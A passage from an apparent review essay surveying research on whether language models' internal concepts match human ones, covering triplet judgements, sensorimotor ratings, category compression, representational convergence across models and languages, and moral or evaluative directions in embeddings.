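Suppose each vector's two numbers stand for food and drink, with the tomato at (2, 0), milk at (1, 2), wine at (0, 2) and the table at (0, 0). The dot product of the tomato and milk is 2, and both have a dot product of 0 with the table, so the probability that people pair the tomato with milk should be $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or 79%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a dot product of 4, and the probability of pairing the tomato with milk falls to 12%. One fixed set of vectors can therefore account for choices that change with the context. In practice, a program adjusts the numbers to fit the choices people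 made, while keeping as many numbers as possible at zero.

The largest collection of these choices is called THINGS. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that it contains 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about images of 1,854 objects. That is only about 0.4% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such judgements from models. As Ramidi and Scharp note, the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both long out of date. The choices could be represented in 66 dimensions, which people could interpret as features such as being related to animals or having a fine-grained pattern. The objects clustered much as they do for people. The vectors also corresponded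 closely to activity patterns in several regions of the human brain, including ones that respond selectively to faces and to places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts share fundamental similarities with people's but are not identical to them.

However, the 66 dimensions summarise the models' answers, not their activations. The answers follow a human-like pattern, but a model could produce that pattern from vectors arranged quite differently. The fitting method also makes interpretable dimensions more likely, because it rules out negative numbers and favours zeros.

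A more direct test compares the model's own vectors for three objects, finds the two most similar, and counts the remaining object as the odd one out. In the table above, pasta and noodles are the most similar pair, so the model's odd one out is roses. People would choose roses too, even though the two tables correlate at only 0.5. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) applied this kind of test to Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The model scored below the best possible result, which is about 68% because people often disagree about the same triplet.

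The choice of task also affects how closely a model's concepts appear to match human ones. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared the results of listing an object's features, choosing the odd one out and rating pairs for similarity. People's answers produced much the same structure in all three tasks. A model's feature lists accounted for 78% to 89% of the variance in the human structures, but its pair ratings accounted for only 14% to 51%. That model is old, and its ratings may have poorly reflected what its vectors contained. Still, a single task is not enough to establish how a model organises its concepts.

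### Smell, touch and movement

People learn about flowers partly by smelling and touching them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this knowledge text preserves by having four models rate about 4,400 words. The models were 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven rating scales covered features such as how arousing or how easy to imagine a thing is, six covered the senses, and five covered actions with different parts of the body. When asked how much it experienced each word through the senses, ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead.

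They compared the models' ratings with those of several thousand people. On all seven non-sensorimotor scales, they found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with a person less than another person would. The same was true for four of the six senses, but only two of the five parts of the body. The other three models didn't reach this standard on any sensory or motor scale. GPT-4's ratings of valence correlated at 0.93 with people's, but these ratings don't distinguish moral good from other kinds of good.

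Xu and colleagues also used RSA, treating a word's ratings within each group of scales as its vector. They describe a steady decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features, but the pattern differed between OpenAI's and Google's models. For OpenAI's, the average correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, and about 0.21 lower for motor features. For Google's, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. Movement may be hard to learn from text because people rarely describe it or because learning it requires a body, and the ratings aren't enough to tell which.

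Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 was trained on images and GPT-3.5 wasn't, and GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the scales most closely tied to vision, including touch. The strength of a scale's tie to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Google's pair of models. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Xu and colleagues report that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so images can't be the only way to reach that level.

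### Categories and compression

The word "bird" covers thousands of species, but people consider some, such as robins, more typical than others, such as penguins. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings reflect both the categories and these differences in typicality. They digitised psychologists' ratings from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 models.

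The researchers sorted each model's vectors into clusters and measured how well these agreed with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The models' initial embeddings averaged about 0.45 and their best layers about 0.55. For most models, the correlation between the embeddings and people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category was below 0.2. These correlations come from the initial embeddings, before a model adds any context, so they could understate what the later layers contain.

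Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a matter of compression. Their score for a way of sorting items adds up two costs:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\log_2 N-\frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2}_{\text{distortion}}$$

There are $N$ items with vectors $e_i$, and cluster $c$ contains $n_c$ of them, with average $\bar e_c$. Complexity is the number of bits of information an item's cluster gives about which item it is. Distortion is how widely items spread around their cluster's average, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

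A robin, a sparrow, a penguin and a seal might be at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line that mostly reflects where animals live. Grouping the robin with the sparrow and the penguin with the seal gives a complexity of 1 and a distortion of 0.25, for a total of 1.25 when $\beta$ = 1. Grouping the penguin with the other birds and leaving the seal by itself lowers the complexity to 0.81 but raises the distortion to 3.5, for a total of 4.31. The zoologically correct grouping is therefore a much worse compression.

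Shani and colleagues found that models score better than people on this trade-off. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more nuance. But the way they are compared may partly guarantee this result. The formula requires a vector for every item, and human categories don't include vectors. If researchers use the model's vectors, the human categories are at a disadvantage, because the clustering method is designed to find groups with low spread in that space. Penguins also belong with robins for reasons, such as ancestry, that a single overall distance may not reflect. The weak match on typicality doesn't have this problem and is better evidence of a real difference.

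### Possible, impossible and nonsensical events

Concepts also determine what people think could happen. Chilling a drink with ice is common, doing it with snow is unusual, doing it with fire is impossible, and doing it with yesterday makes no sense. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in language models that separate these four kinds of event. To compare any two kinds, they took many pairs of nearly identical sentences, subtracted one sentence's activations at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences. A direction classifies a new pair correctly if the right sentence has the larger projection onto it.

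The probability a model assigns to a sentence is an alternative measure, but it also depends on how common the words are and how well they go together. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense even though its words belong to one topic, while the same sentence with "traveler" is odd but possible. In another test set, "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so adding up word vectors couldn't distinguish them. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probability for every pair of categories in the new test sets, sometimes by a wide margin.

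The directions also worked on new kinds of sentences. The nonsensical sentences used to build them relied on abstract nouns, as in baking a cake inside a sigh, while those in two of the test sets described lifeless things acting like people. So the directions seem to capture something more general than the original examples.

These results show that people can decode the categories. Lepori and colleagues then used the projections as coordinates and compared them with how people sorted the sentences. Sentences of the same kind formed clusters, and people disagreed more about those that fell between clusters. The models' arrangement therefore reflects people's uncertainty as well as the experts' labels, which is much stronger evidence than decoding alone that it resembles the human one. Lepori and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that adding these directions to a model's activations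 changes the text it produces. Such experiments can help show whether the model uses the information, which comparisons with human judgements cannot establish.

### Do larger models match people better?

A model's concepts of events do match human ones. Lepori and colleagues studied models with up to 13 billion weights and found a clear gap at about 2 billion. Below that size, the directions that distinguish kinds of events carried over less well, and sentence probability separated probable events from nonsense better than the directions did. The distinctions appeared in a consistent order as models grew. The smallest models could already tell nonsense from everything else. Larger ones separated probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The distinctions appeared in the same order during one model's training. Young children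 also find it hard to tell improbable events from impossible ones.

For categories, size mattered much less. In the comparison by Shani and colleagues, BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, had one of the best scores, 0.60, and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Even word2vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of much newer models. BERT's design could explain its score. It is an encoder, so it fills in a gap using the words on both sides, whereas chatbots use only the words before it. However, there are few large encoders to compare it with, because developers now mostly build models that predict the next word.

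These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Lepori and colleagues looked for the direction that best captured one distinction and could ignore everything else in the activations. Shani and colleagues used overall distances between the vectors for single words, which reflect everything the vectors contain. A larger model can learn a fine distinction that a smaller one lacks, but also add so much other information that its overall distances are no more human-like. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are weak evidence about the effect of size, since those models also differ in training.

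We also can't safely extend either trend to the largest current models. Shani and colleagues had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their developers don't release the embeddings. Researchers can still ask a closed model for odd-one-out choices or ratings, but they can't examine its embeddings that way.

### Good for prediction, poor for measurement

When a word's vector is used to predict the next word, it contains information besides the word's meaning, such as its frequency, grammar and capitalization. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for the kind of thing the word stands for and the second for how common the word is. "Robin" is at (0, 0), "eagle" at (1, 4) and "hammer" at (3, 0). A classifier can learn to use only the first number, which separates the birds from the hammer. But "robin" is 3 away from "hammer" and 4.1 away from "eagle", so judging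 by distance would make a robin seem more like a hammer than like an eagle.

Developers mostly judge embeddings by how well they predict or retrieve text, but a scientist who wants to measure meaning needs distances and directions that are stable, that people can interpret, and that don't change with punctuation. Plisiecki calls this difference the prediction-measurement gap. He proposes checking the last requirement with a ratio. If "The nurse lied" has a similarity of 0.7 to the same sentence in capitals and 0.9 to "The nurse died", the ratio is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. A value below 1 means that the embedding reflects spelling more than meaning.

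He argues that older embeddings, which give each word a single vector, are still attractive for measurement because they leave out many of these irrelevant signals and researchers can interpret a vector by looking up its nearest neighbours. Activations separate a word's senses, which these embeddings can't do, but they mix meaning with grammar and spelling in proportions that vary by layer, and it is often unclear which layer to measure.

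Rescaling the vectors, as whitening does, can bring a model's distances closer to people's judgements without adding any information. If we divide the second number in the example by 4, "eagle" moves to (1, 1), which is 1.4 from "robin", while "hammer" is still 3 away. Multiplying by 4 reverses the change, so no information is lost either. A poor match may therefore mean that the researchers used an unsuitable scale, not that the model lacks the concept. Getting a good match by rescaling also doesn't show that the model itself gives less weight to how common a word is.

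The gap would matter if a developer scored new acts by their similarity to acts people have already judged, as the agents of Wynn and colleagues do. An embedding that works well in a search engine might place a report of a theft near a report of a rescue because both are in capitals, and the rescue's score would then raise the theft's. One possible remedy is to train the model to agree more closely with people. A simpler precaution is to rewrite each report in several styles and check that its score stays the same.

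## Do different models, languages and cultures share one set of concepts?

If all capable learners ended up with the same concepts, a capable model would learn human concepts without special effort from developers, who could concentrate on getting it to act on them. Several researchers have proposed that learners do converge, and there is some evidence for this with concepts of things like cats and trucks. For alignment, it matters more whether learners also converge on concepts like dignity and fairness, which people dispute.

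### Two hypotheses about convergence

John Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, also proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is that most physical systems have compact summaries, that very different learners will find roughly the same summaries, and that people's everyday concepts are among them. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, to predict how it will affect her. If the hypothesis is right, any competent AI would have a concept of trees much like ours.

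The hypothesis fits physical objects best, because it concerns what affects other things at a distance. The unfairness of a person's will, for example, affects distant things only through people who care about it, so representing fairness is useful to a learner only if it has to predict people. Language models do have to predict people, or at least what people write.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows. The hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as shadows of the world, and holds that larger networks recover more of the world behind them.

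To test this, they used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item $i$, they listed its $k$ nearest neighbours according to each model, $N_k^{a}(i)$ and $N_k^{b}(i)$, and measured how far the lists overlapped:

$$s_i=\frac{|N_k^{a}(i)\cap N_k^{b}(i)|}{k}$$

With $k$ = 10, the score is 0.2 if the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a tram and the ten captions nearest to its caption have two items in common. The study used 1,024 items, so two unrelated models would average about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

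Models may converge on similar representations for three reasons. A network that only has to separate cats from trucks can do it by detecting wheels, but each further task rules out more of these shortcuts. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Finally, training tends to favour simple solutions, and there are fewer of these than complex ones.

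They also give a formal argument, which extends the result that word2vec's dot products approximate pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. If dogs and leashes occur together three times as often as chance would predict, so do their pictures and their names, and the PMI is ln 3 = 1.10 in both cases. For networks that learn from what occurs together, this gives

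$$f_{\text{image}}(a)\cdot f_{\text{image}}(b)-c_1=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=f_{\text{text}}(a)\cdot f_{\text{text}}(b)-c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The two networks therefore arrange the events in the same way.

Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Many captions fit one photograph, and Huh and colleagues credit a reviewer with asking how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They accept that agreement may be limited to the information that the two kinds of data share. Most value concepts are also hard to convey in a picture, so the argument is weakest for the concepts that matter most to alignment.

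### Matching pictures to words without examples

Ramidi and Scharp defend a more modest claim, the Representational Alignment Hypothesis, which is that representations learned separately from text, images, sound and brain activity have a common structure. They point out that the Platonic hypothesis combines this claim with four others that do not follow from it: that the common structure is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it reveals the fundamental structure of reality.

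Some striking evidence for shared concepts comes from matching pictures to words using distances alone, without telling either model which picture goes with which word. Suppose a vision model sorts photographs into three unlabelled groups, P, Q and R, with distances of 1 between P and Q, 4 between P and R, and 5 between Q and R. In a language model, the distances are 0.2 between "cat" and "dog", 0.7 between "dog" and "truck", and 0.9 between "cat" and "truck". Matching the closest pairs makes P and Q the two animals, and matching the most distant pairs makes Q and R the cats and the trucks. Q must therefore be the cats, P the dogs and R the trucks.

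*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) applied this method to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A program grouped the pictures by their vectors, then assigned a word to each group so that the distances between words best matched the distances between groups. The best combination of models labelled 51.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Ten words can be assigned to ten groups in 3,628,800 ways, so this result shows that the arrangements of words and pictures have a good deal in common. But the program had only ten words to choose from, and ordinary classifiers trained on labelled pictures do much better.

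Ramidi and Scharp also describe translation work in which researchers rotated the word vectors of one language onto those of another without using a dictionary. The resulting word-for-word translations were about as good as those from methods that used one, at least for common pairs such as English and Spanish. In another study, a simulated learner with a vocabulary of about 21 words matched two new words to two new pictures correctly about 80% of the time. With 83 words, its accuracy rose to about 90%. A child who knows more words might likewise find it easier to work out what a new one means.

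### Does the agreement survive stricter tests?

Unrelated representations can look alike for purely statistical reasons. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such reasons. Measures that use all the distances at once give higher scores to wider models, which have more numbers per vector, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of scoring high by chance alone.

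To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each picture had the wrong caption, and repeated the calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They counted only agreement beyond what shuffling typically produced. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared on measures of overall structure. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but not at matching distances. They call this weaker finding the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, since Aristotle wrote about relations between things.

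Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models agree very closely even about neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make of car, so the two can make sensible choices and still pick different cars.

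When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap among ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, which is below one in a million for the larger collection. However, identical representations would score 1 at any collection size, and pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of each collection instead, agreement between pictures and text stayed about the same as the collection grew. The models therefore seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently.

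Models do share some of the details. In a further test with ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Koepke and colleagues compared how models order the pictures within a single class. Agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% as high as agreement among vision models. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

Researchers also dispute whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that agreement levelled off among recent ones when ability was measured by reasoning and general knowledge. The trend partly continued on older measures of how well models predict text. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are informative enough, so the short Wikipedia captions may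 explain some of the levelling off. It also found that agreement between vision and language models remains far below agreement between models of the same kind.

The choice of measure affects nearly all of these results. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when researchers compare nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by listing the tests on which they agree, instead of using one overall score. For value alignment, that list would have to include tests on values, but so far most of the tests use captioned pictures.

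### Where might the shared structure come from?

Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a shared structure but deny that it reveals reality at its most fundamental level. If someone warms one hand, cools the other, and then puts both in the same bowl of water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. "Hot" in this sense describes how people experience the water, yet the word has a stable place in every embedding. Even philosophers who think that "good" describes something real often hold that goodness depends on more basic facts.

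They also describe three ways in which the structure could be less universal than it looks:

- It may come from the algorithms. Many training methods pull related items together and spread the rest out, so they could impose similar shapes on different data.
- It may come from human brains. Cameras record the light that people can see, usually from the height of human eyes, and microphones record the frequencies that people can hear. Even the data that seems most objective is a selection made for people.
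- It may come from conditions on Earth. An intelligence from a planet with different light, gravity and living things might arrange its concepts quite differently.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. A frog's brain state might track flies or any small dark moving thing, and it is similarly unclear what a model represents, even when another model agrees with it. For example, two models that agree perfectly about which acts are fair might both represent "fair, or described as fair by someone persuasive".

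Ramidi and Scharp call their own explanation a cycle of representation. It extends the causal chain from people's experience to their words to include pictures and sounds. People perceive the world, act in it, notice the results, and produce texts and pictures. If one person photographs a dog and another describes it, the photograph and the description have a common cause. Not every word has to refer to something, as long as it belongs to a system of representations that came about in this way.

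This reading is more plausible than the Platonic one and needs fewer assumptions, but it is hard to test because almost all available data comes from people. Ramidi and Scharp suggest building simulated worlds whose true structure is known, generating pictures, sounds and text from them, and checking what separately trained models recover. Comparisons with other species would also help.

If the world itself fixes the concepts, a future system that learns mostly from its own experiments should still arrive at ours, but if they come from human experience, there is little reason to expect this unless the system learns from human data. Neither explanation guarantees agreement about fairness, since people's experience of fairness differs more than their experience of trucks.

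### From trucks to fairness

Human languages don't fully agree even about ordinary objects. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (2020), Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan used embeddings to compare the neighbours of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Words for numbers, quantities and relatives matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. Languages matched better if their speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures. This counts against the idea that the world itself fixes our concepts, because natural kinds should then be among the best matches.

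A value word can also lose part of its meaning as it passes between people. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Interpretation as Linear Transformation*, represents each person's standards as the dimensions of a private space, and communication as a linear map from one space to another. Suppose Ana judges political arrangements by whether anyone interferes with people and by whether people have the means to do what they want. Ben considers only interference. The map from Ana to Ben keeps the number for interference and drops the number for means:

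$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}=3,\qquad T\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}=0$$

If Ana's concept of freedom is (3, 2), Ben understands a narrower version of it. If it is (0, 2), he understands none of it, even if both of them are honest and reason perfectly. Amornbunchornvej offers no data, and real communication is surely not linear. But the model helps us see an assumption in the work on translation. Researchers who match two languages by rotation assume that neither has a dimension the other lacks, because a rotation can't drop a dimension. For value words, it would be better to fit a map that can drop dimensions and see whether it does.

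### The same dilemma in several languages

Two earlier studies looked for moral directions in more than one language. In one of them, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), Katharina Hämmerl and colleagues projected phrases onto a moral direction in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. They also had models complete a questionnaire on moral attitudes and compared the answers with those of people from different countries. The models' moral leanings differed between languages, but these differences didn't necessarily match those between people from different countries.

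In 2024, Shaoyang Xu, Deyi Xiong and colleagues studied seven kinds of value in 16 languages. They found directions for these values in every family of models they tested, but the directions were inconsistent between languages. Transfer was mostly from languages with a lot of training text to languages with little. A model might therefore apply an English-language concept of fairness in Swahili. The two languages would then appear to agree, but this would not be evidence of how Swahili speakers understand fairness.

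Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested twelve Chinese social values, which the Chinese state promotes as "core socialist values": prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. The researchers took topics from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and used a language model to write dilemmas in which one action upholds the value and the other sacrifices it, typically for short-term or personal gain. Two reviewers cut 19,200 dilemmas to 14,400, and the team translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, with human checks.

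Four open models rated how much each action that upheld a value resembled what they would choose. For Mistral-7B, the average rating was 63.6 in Chinese, 79.6 in Japanese, 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. For Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, all four averages were between 89.0 and 93.7. Mistral-7B's low score in Chinese may reflect poor Chinese rather than different values, because its developers trained it mostly on English.

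The form of the question affected Qwen3-8B's results far more than the language did. The results were quite different when the model had to choose between the two actions. Its average probability of choosing the one that upheld the value was between 61.7% and 62.7% in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian. The probability varied more between values than between languages, from about 55–58% for freedom to about 69–71% for justice.

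Xu and colleagues also derived a direction for each value from the Chinese dilemmas and used it to steer the models in the other five languages. This raised the scores in all five, and they conclude that the languages partly share representations of the values. But the rejected action usually puts personal gain first, so a simpler explanation might be that all twelve directions represent little more than unselfishness. One could check this by steering with the direction for patriotism and seeing whether the scores for friendliness rise just as much.

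Even without this problem, the study couldn't show that cultures share the concepts. All six versions contain the same dilemmas, which were based on Chinese news and come with a Chinese account of the right answer. The Arabic version shows how a model treats that account in Arabic, but not what Arabic speakers mean by justice. To find that out, researchers would have to collect dilemmas and judgements from each community separately before comparing the results.

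### Whose "fair"?

Alignment researchers rarely specify whose concept of a value they mean. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 papers that cite them, and kept those that focused on values. Two people then read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

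| What the papers do | Share |
|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Don't identify a group whose values the model should follow | 91% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Treat values as unchanging | 53% |
| Describe values in their social context | 3% |

These percentages are imprecise. On whether a paper defines values, pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether values are static, they agreed 51% of the time. The choice of starting papers also affects the result, since all four are about learning from human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them will tend to use preferences too. Still, even much lower figures would mean that many papers try to align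 models with something they never describe. Smart and colleagues quote one of the four starting papers, which is more explicit than most in acknowledging that it aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

Relying on preferences causes trouble when people disagree about what a value word means. Suppose raters compare two ways of dividing a prize, and 60% call equal shares fairer while 40% prefer shares that reflect each person's work. A standard scoring model gives each answer a score $r$ and fits

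$$P(\text{equal preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{equal}}-r_{\text{work}})}}$$

so the difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The model would learn exactly the same number if every rater were torn and chose equal shares six times out of ten. It can't tell a community of undecided people from one with two firm camps. An assistant that simply maximises the score will propose equal shares every time, so the 40% never get the answer they consider fair.

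Averaging directions also hides the disagreement. Suppose "unfair to fair" runs along (1, 0) for people who favour equal shares and along (0, 1) for those who favour rewarding work. An equal split between a hard worker and an idle one might be at (1, −1), so the first group would score it 1 and the second −1. Its projection onto the average direction, (0.5, 0.5), is 0, the same as for an act that nobody cares about. Separate directions for the two groups would reveal the dispute, but somebody would still have to decide which direction the assistant should follow, or when it should ask the user what "fair" should mean.

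## Can moral value be read from a model separately from other kinds of good?

A direction has to distinguish moral value from other kinds of good before anyone can choose between different ideas of fairness. A direction made by subtracting the representations of bad things from those of good things might capture only what kind acts, tasty meals and healthy trees have in common. People's ratings of words have a large shared component of this kind, so we should expect some overlap in a model too, but it is hard to know how much is too much.

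### The evaluation dimension

In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) had people rate words on scales between opposites, such as soft and hard, a method they called the semantic differential. The ratings have few independent dimensions because the scales are correlated. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one way to measure such overlap. It finds the direction along which a set of items varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If ratings from soft to hard and from kind to cruel have the same spread and a positive correlation $r$, the first component accounts for $(1+r)/2$ of their total variation. With $r$ = 0.6 that is 80%, so replacing the two ratings with a single number loses a fifth of the variation.

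*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) recounts how researchers could reduce ratings of hundreds of words on dozens of scales to three dimensions with little loss: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). They found much the same three dimensions in many countries.

The evaluation dimension covers more than moral value. In the American survey that Kozlowski and colleagues analysed, "fraud" and "thief" are at one end of this dimension and "peace" and "graceful" are at the other, and the scale from sick to healthy is one of those most closely tied to it. A model with only this dimension would represent illness in the same way as mild wickedness. But three dimensions don't capture all the variation in the ratings, and the remaining variation could include the difference between being ill and being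 wicked.

### Early moral directions

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, reported the first moral direction in a transformer. They put verbs that earlier work had identified as positive, neutral or negative, such as "help", "love", "lie" and "steal", into questions like "Should I lie?" They then embedded each question with a version of BERT and took the first principal component, which accounted for about 26% of the variation, as the moral direction.

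To test the direction, the researchers asked people yes-or-no questions about 117 actions, such as whether one should kill time. In two surveys, one of 29 students and one of 234 people online, the direction's scores had correlations of 0.78 and 0.79 with the share of people who said yes. The scores also depended on context. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, almost as low as "eating humans" at −0.7, while it scored 0.8 based on the online group's answers. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1.

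PCA finds the direction along which the chosen items vary most, whether or not that direction reflects morality. When Schramowski and colleagues used random verbs instead of selected ones, the first component correlated only moderately or not at all with people's answers. Their choice of verbs therefore supplied much of the moral information. The survey questions also mix moral good with other kinds. Nearly everyone said yes to having savings, presumably because it is prudent rather than virtuous.

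Schramowski and colleagues then used the direction to filter GPT-2's output, dropping possible next words that would have given the text a negative score. For toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of ten continuations was toxic fell from 71% to 31%. But a direction that tracked only how unpleasant a text is might have reduced toxicity just as much.

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to wellbeing. It used the first principal component of embeddings from an OpenAI model to judge which of two situations is better for the person in it. The judgments were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a BERT model trained on the task and 50% for guessing. The leading component can therefore appear to represent morality in one set of texts and wellbeing in another. Both may largely be the evaluation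 dimension, though the two studies used different models and texts.

In a 2023 poster, Leshinskaya and Chakroff tested whether moral value could be separated from hedonic value (how good something is for oneself) in GPT-3.5's embeddings, using an unrelated attribute as a control. They could separate both kinds of value from the control attribute but not from each other. "Winning the lottery" got a high moral value and "losing my wallet" a low one, although losing a wallet is only bad luck.

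A single good-bad direction would produce this pattern, because it would be unrelated to the control attribute and would put lottery wins next to good deeds. The separation from the control attribute is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings represent moral value specifically. Leshinskaya and Chakroff concluded that developers must find a way to distinguish kinds of value before language models can make reasonable moral judgements.

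### Overlap among 28 scales

Kozlowski and colleagues asked whether the overlaps in a model's embeddings follow the same pattern as those in people's ratings. Their survey had 1,750 respondents, and about 24 of them rated each word on each scale. They kept the 301 words that are single tokens in the models, and 28 scales, such as kind to cruel and foolish to wise. They built a direction for each scale much as Grand and colleagues did, but from ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful". A word's score on a scale is the cosine similarity between the word's initial embedding and the scale's direction.

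The main results come from three Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion weights. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns. The correlations between the scores and people's ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale, so the scores account for about 9% to 49% of the variation in the ratings.

The 28 scales form 378 pairs. The pairs that overlapped most in the 12-billion-weight model were largely the ones that overlap most for people, and the two sets of overlaps correlated at 0.82. This could have happened just because the 301 words include many soft, kind things, so Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the directions with one another, without using the words. The cosine similarities between directions correlated at 0.76 with the overlaps in the survey. Many of these cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3.

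PCA reduced the models' scores to three components that preserved 40% to 55% of the variation. If the 28 scales were unrelated, three components would preserve only 3/28, or 11%. The first component was clearly evaluation. The second ran from "plain" to "spicy" and was closer to vibrancy than to potency. The third roughly matched activity.

Overlapping directions have side effects when someone moves a word along one of them. Let $f$ and $g$ be two directions of length 1, and move a word's vector $w$ by an amount $s$ along $f$:

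$$(w+s f)\cdot g=w\cdot g+s\cos(f,g)$$

Kozlowski and colleagues moved words by 35% of their vectors' length. For a vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, the projection onto $g$ changes by 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.1. With a cosine of 0.05 it changes by less than 0.02. (They then scaled the vector back to its original length, which changes these figures slightly.)

The researchers tested whether this geometry affects the model's answers. When they made "winter" more beautiful in this way and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel", it became more likely to answer "kind". Across all pairs of scales, the size of these side effects was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two scales. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned pairs shifted answers by about 10 percentage points on average. The effects were smaller in the two larger models.

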